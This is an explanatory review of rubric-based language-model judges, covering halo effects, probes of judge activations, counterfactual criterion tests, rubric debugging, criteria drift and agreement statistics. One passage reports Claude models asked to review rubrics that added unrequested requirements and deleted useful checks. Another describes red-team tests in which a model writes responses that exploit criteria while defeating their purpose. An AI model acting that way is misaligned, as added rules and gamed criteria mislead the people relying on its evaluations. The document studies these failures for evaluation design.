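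Human raters may show at least as much halo as language model judges. On one set of English essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19, while two trained people had 0.36 and 0.47. On a second set, the median judge had 0.37 and the people had 0.53 and 0.59. Sunkavalli treats the comparison as unresolved, because an earlier version in which judges and people scored different essays suggested the opposite, and because the estimates for the same people fell to between 0.00 and 0.26 when the statistical model included only them.

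Scoring each competency in a separate call, without showing the judge the other four, partly remedies this. With six of the cheaper judge models, it reduced the median halo from 0.31 to 0.16. This is the usual argument for checking criteria one at a time, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does so in its main experiments for the same reason. A rubric with 20 criteria then needs 20 calls per response.

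### Verdicts that the criteria don't explain

Some judges score each criterion and then give an overall verdict of their own. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, asked how much of the overall verdict follows from the criterion scores. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions that users had put to chatbots, and had four judge models compare pairs of responses on the same five qualities that *Style Outweighs Substance* had used. They then fitted a regression:

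overall verdict = b₀ + b₁ × correctness + b₂ × completeness + … + b₅ × style + error

A second version added squares and products of the scores, in case the judge combined them in a less simple way. The better of the two fits gives R², the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores account for. The remainder, 1 − R², was as follows:

| Judge model | Unexplained share of the overall verdict |
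|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning first | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, no reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning first | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, no reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

For the last of these, the five scores explain almost none of the variation in who won. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) treats the unexplained part as a measure of implicit bias, meaning influences from outside the rubric. That seems hasty, because a judge that picked its overall verdict at random would also have a large unexplained share, and it would be noisy rather than biased. The prompt also told the judges to consider how much each criterion should matter for the kind of question. A judge that followed this instruction by giving style more weight in poems than in proofs would fit a single regression badly. None of the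 four models is recent, either.

With a fixed combining rule, the verdicts fully explain the total score. When faults subtract from the total, for example, Response B's 0.80 follows from its four verdicts by arithmetic. Implicit aggregation doesn't guarantee this. Even with a fixed rule, the arithmetic explains only the total, and each verdict still comes from the judge model.

### Signals inside the judge model

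When a judge model gives a wrong verdict, it may have lacked the information to get it right, or the information may have been in its activations without determining the verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tried to separate these cases using LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs a good answer with a worse one that looks more impressive. The verdicts of 50 open-weight judge models matched the human label only 45.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts the human label from a judge's activations, and it was right 84.6% of the time.

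The probe could have learned a trivial rule, since always picking the shorter answer scores 79.9% on this benchmark. With the influence of length, position and other surface features removed, the probe still reached 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. So the activations contained information about quality that the verdicts didn't reflect.

Mukherjee and Sitaram show that a probe can decode signals from the judge's activations and that editing the activations can change the verdict. They treat whether the judge relied on those signals when it decided as a separate question, which they leave open. They therefore do not conclude that the judge knew the right answer and gave the wrong one.

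Editing a judge's internals reveals some causes of its judgments that no rubric would list. Judges tend to favor an answer because of its position in the prompt. Switching off a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, cut this bias by 33–54%, while switching off random heads cut it by about 3%. Removing the part of the activations that represents length eliminated the measured bias toward long answers but did not change the judges' agreement with people.

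These results come from judges that compare two answers. On two sets of responses in Indian languages, where judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. This is mildly encouraging for rubrics, because scoring answers singly removes the chance to favor whichever is first or longer. But each set had only 80 human scores, and a probe's failure to improve on a judge's score doesn't show what caused that score.

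### Testing whether a criterion matters

For practical purposes nobody has to trace the cause through the network. It is enough to know which changes to a response change the verdict, and researchers can find that out by the method they use on reward models, changing one thing and scoring again. A rubric makes the experiment more informative because each criterion implies a prediction before anyone runs it. Four versions are useful:

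- Change only the feature that the criterion names. Its verdict should change and the others should not.
- Delete the criterion from the rubric. The new total should follow from the old verdicts, so without the drying criterion Response B should get 5/7, or 0.71, and any other score means that a verdict on something else has moved.
- Reword the criterion without changing its meaning. Nothing should change.
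- Score the criterion alone. The verdict should be the same as when the judge model sees the full rubric.

The total score is a poor guide to whether a judge has passed. Suppose a developer collects 20 responses like Response B, all with sound advice on blotting and a warning about tumble-drying, and deletes only the warning from each. With faults subtracted from the total, every score should fall from 0.80 to 0.50. The average falls to 0.52, which looks like a near-perfect result. These are the (invented) verdicts behind it:

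| Criterion | Weight | Verdicts that should change | Verdicts that changed | Effect on average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot and rinse in cold water | 5 | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | −0.10 |
| Warning about tumble-drying | 3 | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 | −0.18 |
| Steps in numbered order | 2 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 |
| Bleach mixed with vinegar | −4 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.00 |
| Total | | | | −0.28 (predicted: −0.30) |

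The judge gave credit for the missing warning in 8 responses. In 4, it withdrew credit for blotting advice that was still there, as a halo effect would predict. These errors nearly cancel out in the average score.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give these two kinds of error a formal treatment. For a given criterion they define

S = share of irrelevant edits after which the verdict stays the same

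R = share of relevant edits after which the verdict changes

In the example, the same deletion counts as relevant to the drying criterion, where R is 12/20 = 0.60, and irrelevant to the blotting criterion, where S is 16/20 = 0.80. Neither number means much alone. For example, a judge that gives every response the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0, and it would pass any test that only checks whether length or formatting changes its verdict. Chen and colleagues argue that earlier research on judges measured S under various names and neglected R.

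They measured both on a subtle criterion, whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. A relevant edit might change "may improve performance in this basin" to "improves performance in all basins", and human annotators decided which edits changed the right answer. Each of the seven judges had its cut-off set so that S was at least 0.90. On average, S was 0.945 and R was 0.319, which means the judges missed about two thirds of the changes that mattered. All seven were better at noticing when an edit made a claim broader than when it made the claim more confident. A missing laundry tip is surely easier to spot than a missing "may", so these results are better read as a warning about subtle criteria than as a general error rate for rubrics.

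A judge can match many human choices without assessing the quality named in its criterion. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only the surface form of the responses. These predictors reproduced 55–67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

A developer who rewords a criterion for clarity may also change how strict it is. When Sunkavalli gave the judges a paraphrased rubric, their order from strictest to most lenient barely changed for the Portuguese essays (a rank correlation of 0.89) but changed considerably for the English ones (0.56). In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) varied the prompts of ten reasoning models classifying answers as accurate or not. More detailed prompts lowered leniency by as much as 28.9 percentage points, though overall accuracy rarely changed much.

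### Whether smaller questions give better answers

Breaking a judgment into small checks usually changes the prompt, and a longer, more careful prompt could by itself improve a judge. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) compared an undivided judgment, guided by a short list of qualities, with three ways of splitting the task, keeping the judge model, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions the same. Given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, the judge classified the candidate as fully, partly or not supported by the reference.

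The results were clearest on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts. Half the candidate answers were complete, and the rest gave only some of the parts.

| What the judge breaks into claims | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (undivided judgment) | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| The candidate answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
| The reference answer | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% |
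| Both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% |

Splitting the candidate answer into claims made every judge worse. If the full answer names four dates and the candidate gives two of them correctly, a judge that checks the candidate's claims finds two true statements and no sign that anything is missing. Splitting the reference instead gives the judge four dates to look for, though it used 28–29% more tokens than the undivided judgment. On TruthfulQA, however, where the bad candidates repeat popular misconceptions, splitting the candidate worked at least as well as the undivided judgment for every model.

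A rubric written beforehand resembles the split reference. It lists what a good answer contains, so an omission appears as an unmet criterion. It also has the same weakness, because a false statement that no criterion mentions doesn't lower the response's score.

The advantage was this large partly because of how Zhang built the test. The incomplete ASQA candidates contained exactly half of the reference's parts, so the winning design ran almost the same check that had produced the labels. When Zhang labeled 60 candidates by hand using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the candidate beat the undivided judgment for every judge. Whether small checks help depends on whether they test what the final label is based on.

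Bad criteria can be worse than no criteria. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write rubrics and then use them to choose between two responses. They used pairs from JudgeBench, which contains difficult pairs on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and from PPE, which contains human preferences from Chatbot Arena.

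| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% |
| Written after seeing sample responses | 66.8% | 64.7% |
| Broad criteria split, misleading and duplicate ones removed | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| The same, with weights adjusted for correlated criteria | 73.3% | 73.7% |

The rubrics in the second row were perfectly readable, but they lowered the judge's score by about 12 points on both tests. On JudgeBench, most of the recovery came from showing the rubric writer sample responses, before any splitting. Because several things change from row to row, the table doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, which Zhang's experiment does.

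The last row returns to the trouble with scores that move together. Two criteria with a weight of 3 each, which always receive the same verdict, act as one criterion with a weight of 6, so the weights on the page no longer describe what the judge rewards. Shen and colleagues derive a bound on the chance that a weighted rubric picks the wrong response:

P(wrong) ≤ exp(−½ × (wᵀμ)² / (wᵀΣw))

Here w is the vector of weights, μ measures how strongly each criterion points toward the better response, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's errors. If m equally weighted criteria are equally informative and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, they count in the bound as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent criteria. Sunkavalli's halo figures measure something slightly different from ρ, but they give a sense of scale. With a correlation of 0.31, five criteria are equivalent to about 2.2 independent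 ones. Using separate calls lowers the correlation to 0.16, which makes them equivalent to about 3.0.

### A black box with a readable label

A skeptic can say that a rubric judge is a black box, because although the rubric's text is public, the scores come from that text combined with a network that nobody can read. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) accept much of this description in *PReMISE*. They treat a rubric as the specification for a measuring instrument and define the instrument as the judge model and the rubric together, so changing either one produces a different instrument.

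Judge models can give very different scores even when they use the same rubric. Sunkavalli's twelve judges shared a rubric, but the average scores of the strictest and the most lenient differed by 219 points out of 1,000. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model against five judges that shared one set of rubrics, and the resulting HealthBench scores ranged from 0.296 to 0.339. The untrained model scored 0.257, so the gap between the highest and lowest trained scores was about as large as the gain from training with the least effective judge.

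Roy and colleagues evaluate a rubric by asking whether each criterion is clear and covers one thing, whether different judge models give the same scores when using the rubric, whether it helps predict human preferences, and how easily a response can earn a high score while violating a criterion's purpose. For the last test, one model writes responses designed to exploit a criterion, the judge scores them, and a separate model that sees neither the strategy nor the score decides which high-scoring responses violate the criterion's purpose. A judge using a vague criterion such as "helpful, factual, and clear" might give a high score to a fluent customer-service reply that promises a 60-day return window when the shop allows 30.

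None of the six rubric sources tested came first on every measure. Judge models agreed with one another most when they used criteria from a method called AgentEval, though judges that agree can all be making the same mistake. The criteria of Xie and colleagues were the hardest to exploit and the best at predicting preferences, but exploits still succeeded against them in 30% of attempts.

A rubric replaces one question nobody can check with several that a person can. For example, *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) tests how well models understand office documents. Experts first write and verify short assertions that a correct answer should contain. Three judge models then vote on whether the response states each one. The judges don't see the source document because they no longer have to decide what is true. The paper calls their task a "narrower decision", and anyone with the response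 and the assertion can tell whether they got it right.

A person who sees the drying warning in Response B knows that the verdict is correct, even if the judge's stated reason isn't what produced it. Faithful reasons matter more for responses nobody has checked, because a judge that approves answers for looking good will be right only as long as good-looking answers contain the warning. With a reward model, people can disagree with the ranking of two responses, but they can't point to the part of the judgment that went wrong.

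People can check only a small fraction of the verdicts. One pass through the medical training set of Gunjal and colleagues produces 320,000 responses, with 7 to 20 criteria each, so a judge model that checked every criterion separately would give between 2.2 and 6.4 million verdicts. Reviewers can instead estimate the error rate from a sample. If a reviewer finds 20 errors in 200 randomly chosen verdicts on one type of criterion, the error rate is about 10%, give or take 4 points. This would reveal a judge model that makes frequent errors, but the estimate holds only for responses like those in the sample, and a policy's responses keep changing during training.

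The reply is also weaker when the criteria are broad. To check whether a museum proposal uses "engaging language", a reviewer has to form an overall impression of the prose, which is the kind of judgment the rubric was supposed to break into parts.

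## Finding and repairing a fault in a rubric judge

Programmers call a system debuggable if they can trace its faults and fix them. Debugging a judge requires noticing that a score is wrong, finding the cause, changing it, and confirming that the change broke nothing else.

Interpretability helps mainly with locating the cause of a fault. A team may understand every line of its rubric, but without human ratings to compare the scores with, it can't notice a wrong score or tell whether an edit helped. A team with thousands of ratings can repair a judge it doesn't understand by trying different prompts and keeping the one whose scores best match the ratings.

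A fault in a rubric can be hard to notice even with labeled examples. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) had judge models grade security reports on 12 invented cloud computing systems, after planting flaws in some of the reports. Under a rubric written by a language model, only 5.6% of the correct reports passed, while 98.6% of the flawed ones failed. On a test set in which 90% of the reports are flawed, this nearly useless rubric would have an accuracy of 89%. On a balanced set, its accuracy would be 52%, about the same as random guessing. People often build test sets for judges by planting flaws, so Asgari and colleagues recommend reporting both the share of correct outputs that pass and the share of flawed ones that fail.

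### Diagnosing one wrong ranking

Suppose someone deletes the bleach advice from Response A, the numbered answer about the wine stain. The response still lacks the warning about tumble-drying. With faults subtracted from the total, it now scores 0.70 and Response B still scores 0.80, but eight out of ten raters prefer A.

The raters could be wrong. A numbered list looks helpful, and someone who has never set a stain in a shirt with heat may not notice that the warning is missing. If people who know about laundry agree with the judge, the labels need correcting rather than the rubric. But the raters may stand by their choice after someone points out the missing warning.

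The easiest check is to read the eight verdicts (four criteria, two responses) against the text. If a verdict looks wrong, several people can apply that criterion themselves. If they agree with one another but not with the judge, the judge model has made an error. If they disagree with one another, the criterion's wording is ambiguous. If all eight verdicts are right, the fault is in the list of criteria, the weights or the combining rule, and the raters' reasons help show which. Each row below assumes a different finding.

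| Cause | What the check finds | Repair | New score of A | New score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing criterion | Raters liked A's advice on treating a mark that remains after rinsing, which no criterion covers | Add a criterion for it, with weight 3 | 10/13 = 0.77 | 8/13 = 0.62 |
| Wrong weight | Raters care more about numbered steps than the rubric does | Raise that weight from 2 to 4 | 9/12 = 0.75 | 8/12 = 0.67 |
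| Ambiguous wording | A says to air-dry the shirt, and people split on whether that is a warning against tumble-drying | Count any advice that keeps the shirt out of the dryer | 10/10 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| Judge model error | A does warn against the dryer, in its last line, and the judge model missed it | Check that criterion in a separate call, or add an example | 10/10 = 1.00 | 8/10 = 0.80 |
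| Combining rule | The same verdicts still put B first under all three rules described earlier | None, because the rule isn't the cause | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The effect of a change in weight is easy to work out before making it. If n is the weight for numbered steps and d the weight for the drying warning, then

score of A − score of B = (n − d) / (5 + n + d)

so A overtakes B as soon as n is greater than d. A criterion that doesn't belong in the rubric at all is an extreme case of a wrong weight, since its right weight is zero. Most of the harm in the model-written security rubric came from such criteria. They asked, for instance, whether the report recommended a fix, when the task was only to report what was wrong.

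Some faults fit more than one row. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested a HealthBench criterion that a response meets only if it asks the user for no further information. Han and Kim wrote a bad response consisting entirely of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a correct explanation, that the response asked questions and should therefore fail, but then marked the criterion as met. Han and Kim treat this as an ambiguity in how a negated criterion translates into a verdict. But the criterion states which value to output when a step fails, so judge model error seems at least as good a diagnosis. Either way, the explanation made the fault obvious. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict but output only a score, so they could not tell whether the cause was the same.

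The rule that combines the checks into a verdict deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. Asgari and colleagues passed a report only if it met every check. Under that rule, ten checks that each wrongly fail only 5% of correct reports would together pass about 60% of them (0.95 to the tenth power, if the errors are independent), even though each check would look accurate on its own. After three rounds of rewording the checks, only 5.6% of correct reports passed, the same as before. When they kept the judge's answers but allowed one failed check per report, 69.4% passed.

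Asgari and colleagues' results suggest checking the rubric before the judge model when the cause is unclear. With any of three Claude models as judge, hand-written checks passed 96–100% of correct reports, while generated checks passed 0–4%. Sunkavalli found wide gaps between judges that shared an essay rubric. The judges may have differed less here because the checks were specific yes-or-no questions and all three judges came from one model family. When Asgari and colleagues instead used a generic scale from 1 to 5 and passed only reports with top marks, the same three judges passed 12.5%, 56.2% and 79.2% of the correct reports. The choice of judge model probably matters more when the criteria leave more to its judgment.

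People can notice a wrong ranking from a reward model that outputs a single number as easily as one from a rubric judge, and they can also rerun old cases after a change. But they need experiments such as paired rewrites to find the cause of the error, and correcting the model usually means retraining it, which alters all its weights at once.

### Coverage, precision and contribution

One pair of responses can't settle which repair is right. Adding a criterion and raising a weight both put A ahead, so the choice depends on what each does to other pairs. Xie and colleagues define three statistics for judging a criterion across a whole set of pairs:

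coverage = pairs in which the criterion favors one response / all pairs

precision = pairs in which it favors the response people preferred / pairs in which it favors either

contribution = accuracy of the full rubric − accuracy without the criterion

The following table covers eight invented pairs of answers about the wine stain. A plus means the criterion favors the response people preferred, a minus means it favors the other one, and a zero means it favors neither. The last column adds up the weights. Pair 5 contains the edited Response A and Response B.

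| Pair | Blot and rinse (5) | Drying warning (3) | Numbered steps (2) | Bleach with vinegar (−4) | Lead of the preferred response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | + | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | + | 0 | − | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | + | − | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | − | + | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | − | + | 0 | −1 |
| 6 | + | + | − | 0 | 6 |
| 7 | 0 | + | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | − | 0 | −2 |

The rubric ranks six of the eight pairs correctly, an accuracy of 75%. Counting a tie as a miss, the statistics are:

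| Criterion | Coverage | Precision | Accuracy without it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blot and rinse | 3/8 | 3/3 | 5/8 | 12.5 points |
| Drying warning | 5/8 | 4/5 | 5/8 | 12.5 points |
| Numbered steps | 6/8 | 1/6 | 6/8 | 0 |
| Bleach with vinegar | 1/8 | 1/1 | 5/8 | 12.5 points |

The numbered-steps criterion separates the responses more often than any other criterion, but it nearly always favors the wrong one. It does little damage only because its weight of 2 rarely outweighs the other criteria. The bleach criterion matters in only one pair, but the rubric would get that pair wrong without it. The drying warning's 12.5 points are a net figure, because removing that criterion makes the rubric get pairs 3 and 7 wrong and pair 5 right.

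Raising the weight of numbered steps to 4 corrects pair 5, but it reverses pair 3, and in pair 4 a tidy list that recommends chlorine gas now gets the same score as a safe answer in plain prose. Accuracy drops to 5/8. If the new criterion about leftover marks separates only the responses in pair 5, adding it raises accuracy to 7/8. The raters of pair 5 probably liked the extra advice rather than the numbering.

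Real criteria are rarely so clear-cut. The five broad criteria that Xie and colleagues derived from human preferences had a precision of only 59% to 68%. Fidelity to narrative and context was the most precise criterion but contributed the least (3.7 points). Clarity contributed the most (7.1 points) and separated the responses in 98% of pairs.

Roy and colleagues also tested a simple repair based on precision. They dropped criteria that too rarely favored the response people had chosen and left the rest unchanged. A brevity criterion, for example, may distinguish between the responses in many pairs but favor the chosen one only about half the time. Dropping such criteria raised the judges' average accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%.

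Contribution can mislead when criteria overlap. If two criteria always give the same verdict, removing either may change nothing, so both show a contribution of zero, yet removing both could be a serious loss. For rubrics in which an output must meet every check, Asgari and colleagues share out the credit instead:

credit of a check = sum, over the flawed outputs it failed, of 1 / (number of checks that failed that output)

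The same sum over correct outputs gives the check's blame. If two checks both fail a flawed report, each gets half a point of credit. A check that fails it alone gets a full point and a "unique catch", which would be lost if the check were deleted. These shares are exact Shapley values, a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among players. They have the same limits as the simpler statistics. For example, a check for a rare flaw earns no credit if no labeled case contains that flaw, even if the check is necessary.

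### Whether an edit stays local

Editing one part of a rubric can change scores across many responses, even though part of the appeal of rubrics is that edits should be local. For example, raising the weight of numbered steps to 4 increases the divisor from 10 to 12. Response B then falls from 0.80 to 0.67 with all its verdicts unchanged, while the original Response A, which includes bleach, rises from 0.30 to 0.42. A company that shows users only answers scoring above 0.75 would stop showing Response B, even though it is a good answer.

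The more worrying possibility is that a new line changes how the judge model reads the old ones. Asgari and colleagues tested this by putting the same check into shorter and longer lists, which the judge answered in one go. Between 2.1% and 3.5% of the answers changed. Rerunning an unchanged rubric changed 0–3.2%, so the neighboring checks had hardly any effect. This is good evidence that the effects of an edit stay local, but only for specific yes-or-no checks and Claude judges. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) cites research in which changing a scoring rubric, or the order of its attributes, shifted the scores through anchoring, where one number influences the next. Someone who edits a rubric that uses rating scales, or one that the judge reads as a whole, therefore has less reason to expect the other scores to stay the same.

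Editing a criterion can also have too little effect on a judge's verdicts. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 HealthBench conversations without changing the responses. Every verdict should have flipped, but only 16.8% did with responses from Gemma and 32.2% with responses from Llama. A small language model, Mistral-7B, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may have been clumsy, although the researchers manually checked the paired rubrics. Judges also seem to have particular trouble with negation, as the case of the follow-up questions suggests. Still, a developer who rewrites a criterion should check that the verdicts change at all.

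Clarifying an ambiguous criterion can make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with human raters. Han and Kim had five judge models apply rubrics split into small clauses, found the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human ratings. On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, the judges' agreement with one another rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Rewriting randomly chosen clauses had almost no effect, so disagreement helps to locate ambiguity. But the judges' agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement met the standard for improvement that Han and Kim had set in advance. The model rewriting an unclear clause can choose one reading and get every judge to apply it,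 but the procedure gives it no information about which reading the human raters had in mind.

Asking a language model to review the whole rubric can be much worse. Asgari and colleagues asked Claude models to look for ambiguities and gaps in the security rubrics over four rounds. In two runs with Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that the hand-written rubric passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% and 11.1%, largely because the reviewer added requirements that reports recommend fixes. Another rubric, revised earlier to match labeled reports, included a check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness. Opus deleted this check in nearly every case, once calling it "vague". Before the review, the rubric caught all the omissions that its writer hadn't foreseen. Afterwards, it caught 25.0% in one run and 8.3% in the other. Across all the experiments on these reports, the reviewers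 deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught something no other check caught, and only 2 had ever failed a correct report.

Those edits are dangerous because each would look sensible in a list of changes. Even an edit that looks harmless and passes the usual tests can change verdicts on kinds of cases that nobody tested. Sodhi and colleagues also acknowledge that whether the effects of rubric edits carry over to trained policies is still an open question.

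### Criteria drift

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found that people often don't know what they want before they start grading, whereas the repairs so far assume that they do and that the rubric fails to express it. They gave nine professionals who build products with language models a tool for writing and testing criteria. The usual task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they changed those criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift.

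Participants sometimes wanted a new criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and sometimes reinterpreted an existing one without changing its wording. For example, two participants had a criterion that the extracted entities should be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with a single exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted it to mean that most of the entities should be proper nouns. Others couldn't decide whether "Nike" was acceptable when the tweet had said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Another admitted to marking outputs as bad only to stay consistent with earlier grades, so even consistent labels may not reflect the grader's current opinion.

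A study of nine people doing one short task can't show how common drift is, but people also revised their criteria in later studies. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024) tracked users' criteria over successive evaluations and found that some users broadened the points on their scales to allow for a wider range of cultural practices. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared people's criteria before and after they looked at outputs. After seeing the outputs, they were more inclined to add criteria on formatting and readability, while some of their earlier themes became less prominent. The study raises the question of whether people had learned something general about what they want or had fitted their criteria to the few outputs they saw. One way to find out is to apply the old and new criteria to fresh outputs and ask people which verdicts they endorse.

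When a team's standards drift, a rubric has an advantage over preference labels because the team can edit its text. A preference label records only a choice, so the team can't easily tell which old labels are out of date. But drift also makes it hard to write a complete rubric in advance. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) describes Attune, a scoring tool that starts from outputs for this reason, and notes that criteria discovered one at a time must still combine into rules that give a sensible score to every input, including edge cases.

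### Versions and a fixed set of cases

Software teams handle similar problems by numbering every version of a program and rerunning a fixed set of tests after each change. A team maintaining a rubric judge can do the same by saving each version of the criteria, weights, combining rule, judge model and prompt. The model is included because replacing it can change the scores even if the rubric stays the same. After every edit, the team runs the new version on a fixed set of cases that people have labeled. Including cases that exposed earlier faults helps the team notice if an edit brings one back.

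The labels have to come from people. Asgari and colleagues let a language model write its own test reports and revise the rubric whenever the judge's verdict differed from the one the model had intended. The verdicts matched on at least 71 of 72 test reports in every round, yet the judge still failed 94% of the correct reports because the model had written its tests to the same mistaken standard as its rubric. A single revision using 36 labeled reports raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to more than 80%.

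A regression test on a fixed set of cases can miss errors that a revision causes on other cases. One revision changed no verdict on the four computing systems that Asgari and colleagues used for testing, so it passed their regression test. On the other eight systems, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8%. A small sample can also miss changes. If none of 100 randomly chosen verdicts changes after an edit, the edit could still change about 3% of verdicts on similar cases. People also tend to choose edits that fix the cases they have been looking at, so some labeled cases should be held back until the edit is final.

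Stricter rules for accepting edits can help. The best rules Asgari and colleagues found froze any check that came from a person or from human labels, rejected new checks that failed a correct report, and blocked the deletion of any check that caught something the others missed. These rules kept nine out of ten series of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. Roy and colleagues addressed a different fault, responses that score high while defeating a criterion's purpose. They accepted a rewritten criterion only if it reduced such exploits on a separate set of cases without lowering the judges' consistency by more than a set amount. The success rate of attempted exploits fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, and agreement between judges barely changed.

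Criteria drift means that the labels need versions too. If a team decides that most entities must be proper nouns, rather than all of them, some outputs it labeled as bad are now good. Until someone relabels them, a correct edit to the rubric will look like a failure. Scores from different versions of the rubric aren't comparable either, so to check whether a model has improved since the last version, the team has to rescore the old outputs with the new rubric. Otherwise Response B's fall from 0.80 to 0.67 would look like a drop in quality, when only a weight had changed.

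## Measuring agreement with human raters

Whether a rubric judge agrees with people depends on what the researchers counted and how often the people agreed with one another. A judge that matches people's verdicts 90% of the time can still miss most of the faults it is supposed to catch, and one that matches them only 75% of the time can be as close to the group's view as a typical human rater.

### Four measures of agreement

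Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the judge gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. Random guessing scores 50%. The measure uses only the order of the two scores, so it works for reward models, whose scores have no fixed zero, as well as for rubric judges.

For yes-or-no verdicts on a single criterion, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of verdicts that match the human's. It misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose an expert and a judge model both check 100 invented answers about the wine stain for the advice to mix bleach with vinegar:

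| | Judge reports the fault | Judge reports no fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert reports the fault | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Expert reports no fault | 4 | 88 | 92 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100 answers, but the judge missed six of the eight that would fill a laundry room with chlorine gas. The agreement is high mainly because both of them rarely report the fault. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

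kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the expert and the judge would still agree on 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 = 87% of the answers. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or 0.23. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

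Macro-F1 deals with the same problem by scoring each of the two answers separately and averaging the results:

F1 = 2 × matches / (2 × matches + cases where only the expert gave this answer + cases where only the judge did)

Here F1 is 4/14 = 0.29 for "fault" and 176/186 = 0.95 for "no fault", so macro-F1 is 0.62. Balanced accuracy is a close relative. It averages the share of faults that the judge caught (25%) and the share of sound answers that it passed (96%). The table compares this judge with one that never reports the fault at all:

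| Measure | The judge above | A judge that never reports the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 92% |
| Kappa | 0.23 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.62 | 0.48 |

Raw agreement ranks the useless judge higher. Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so kappas from datasets with very different shares of faults aren't directly comparable. The table of counts is more informative than any single number.

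When people and judges give scores on a scale, researchers often use rank correlation. Spearman's version turns each set of scores into ranks and, if there are no ties, computes

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of responses and d is the difference between a response's two ranks. If an expert gives four responses 9, 7, 6 and 4 points and the judge gives them 6, 4, 3 and 1, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two never give the same score. If the judge swaps the middle two, it falls to 0.8. A developer who wants the best of several responses needs only the order, but a company that blocks every answer below a fixed score needs the level to be right as well.

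### The human ceiling

People also disagree with one another, and their agreement on the same items is called the human ceiling. It roughly indicates how much agreement a judge could reasonably achieve, though it is not a strict limit.

Suppose three raters each pick the better of two responses 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them will agree when both are right or both are wrong, or 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with any one rater 80% of the time, well above the 68% agreement between raters that is supposed to be the ceiling. It would agree with the majority of the three 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 90% of the time. The same judge can therefore look better or worse depending on whether researchers compare it with individual raters or with the majority. Comparing a judge's agreement with the majority to the raters' agreement with one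 another overstates how well the judge performs relative to the raters.

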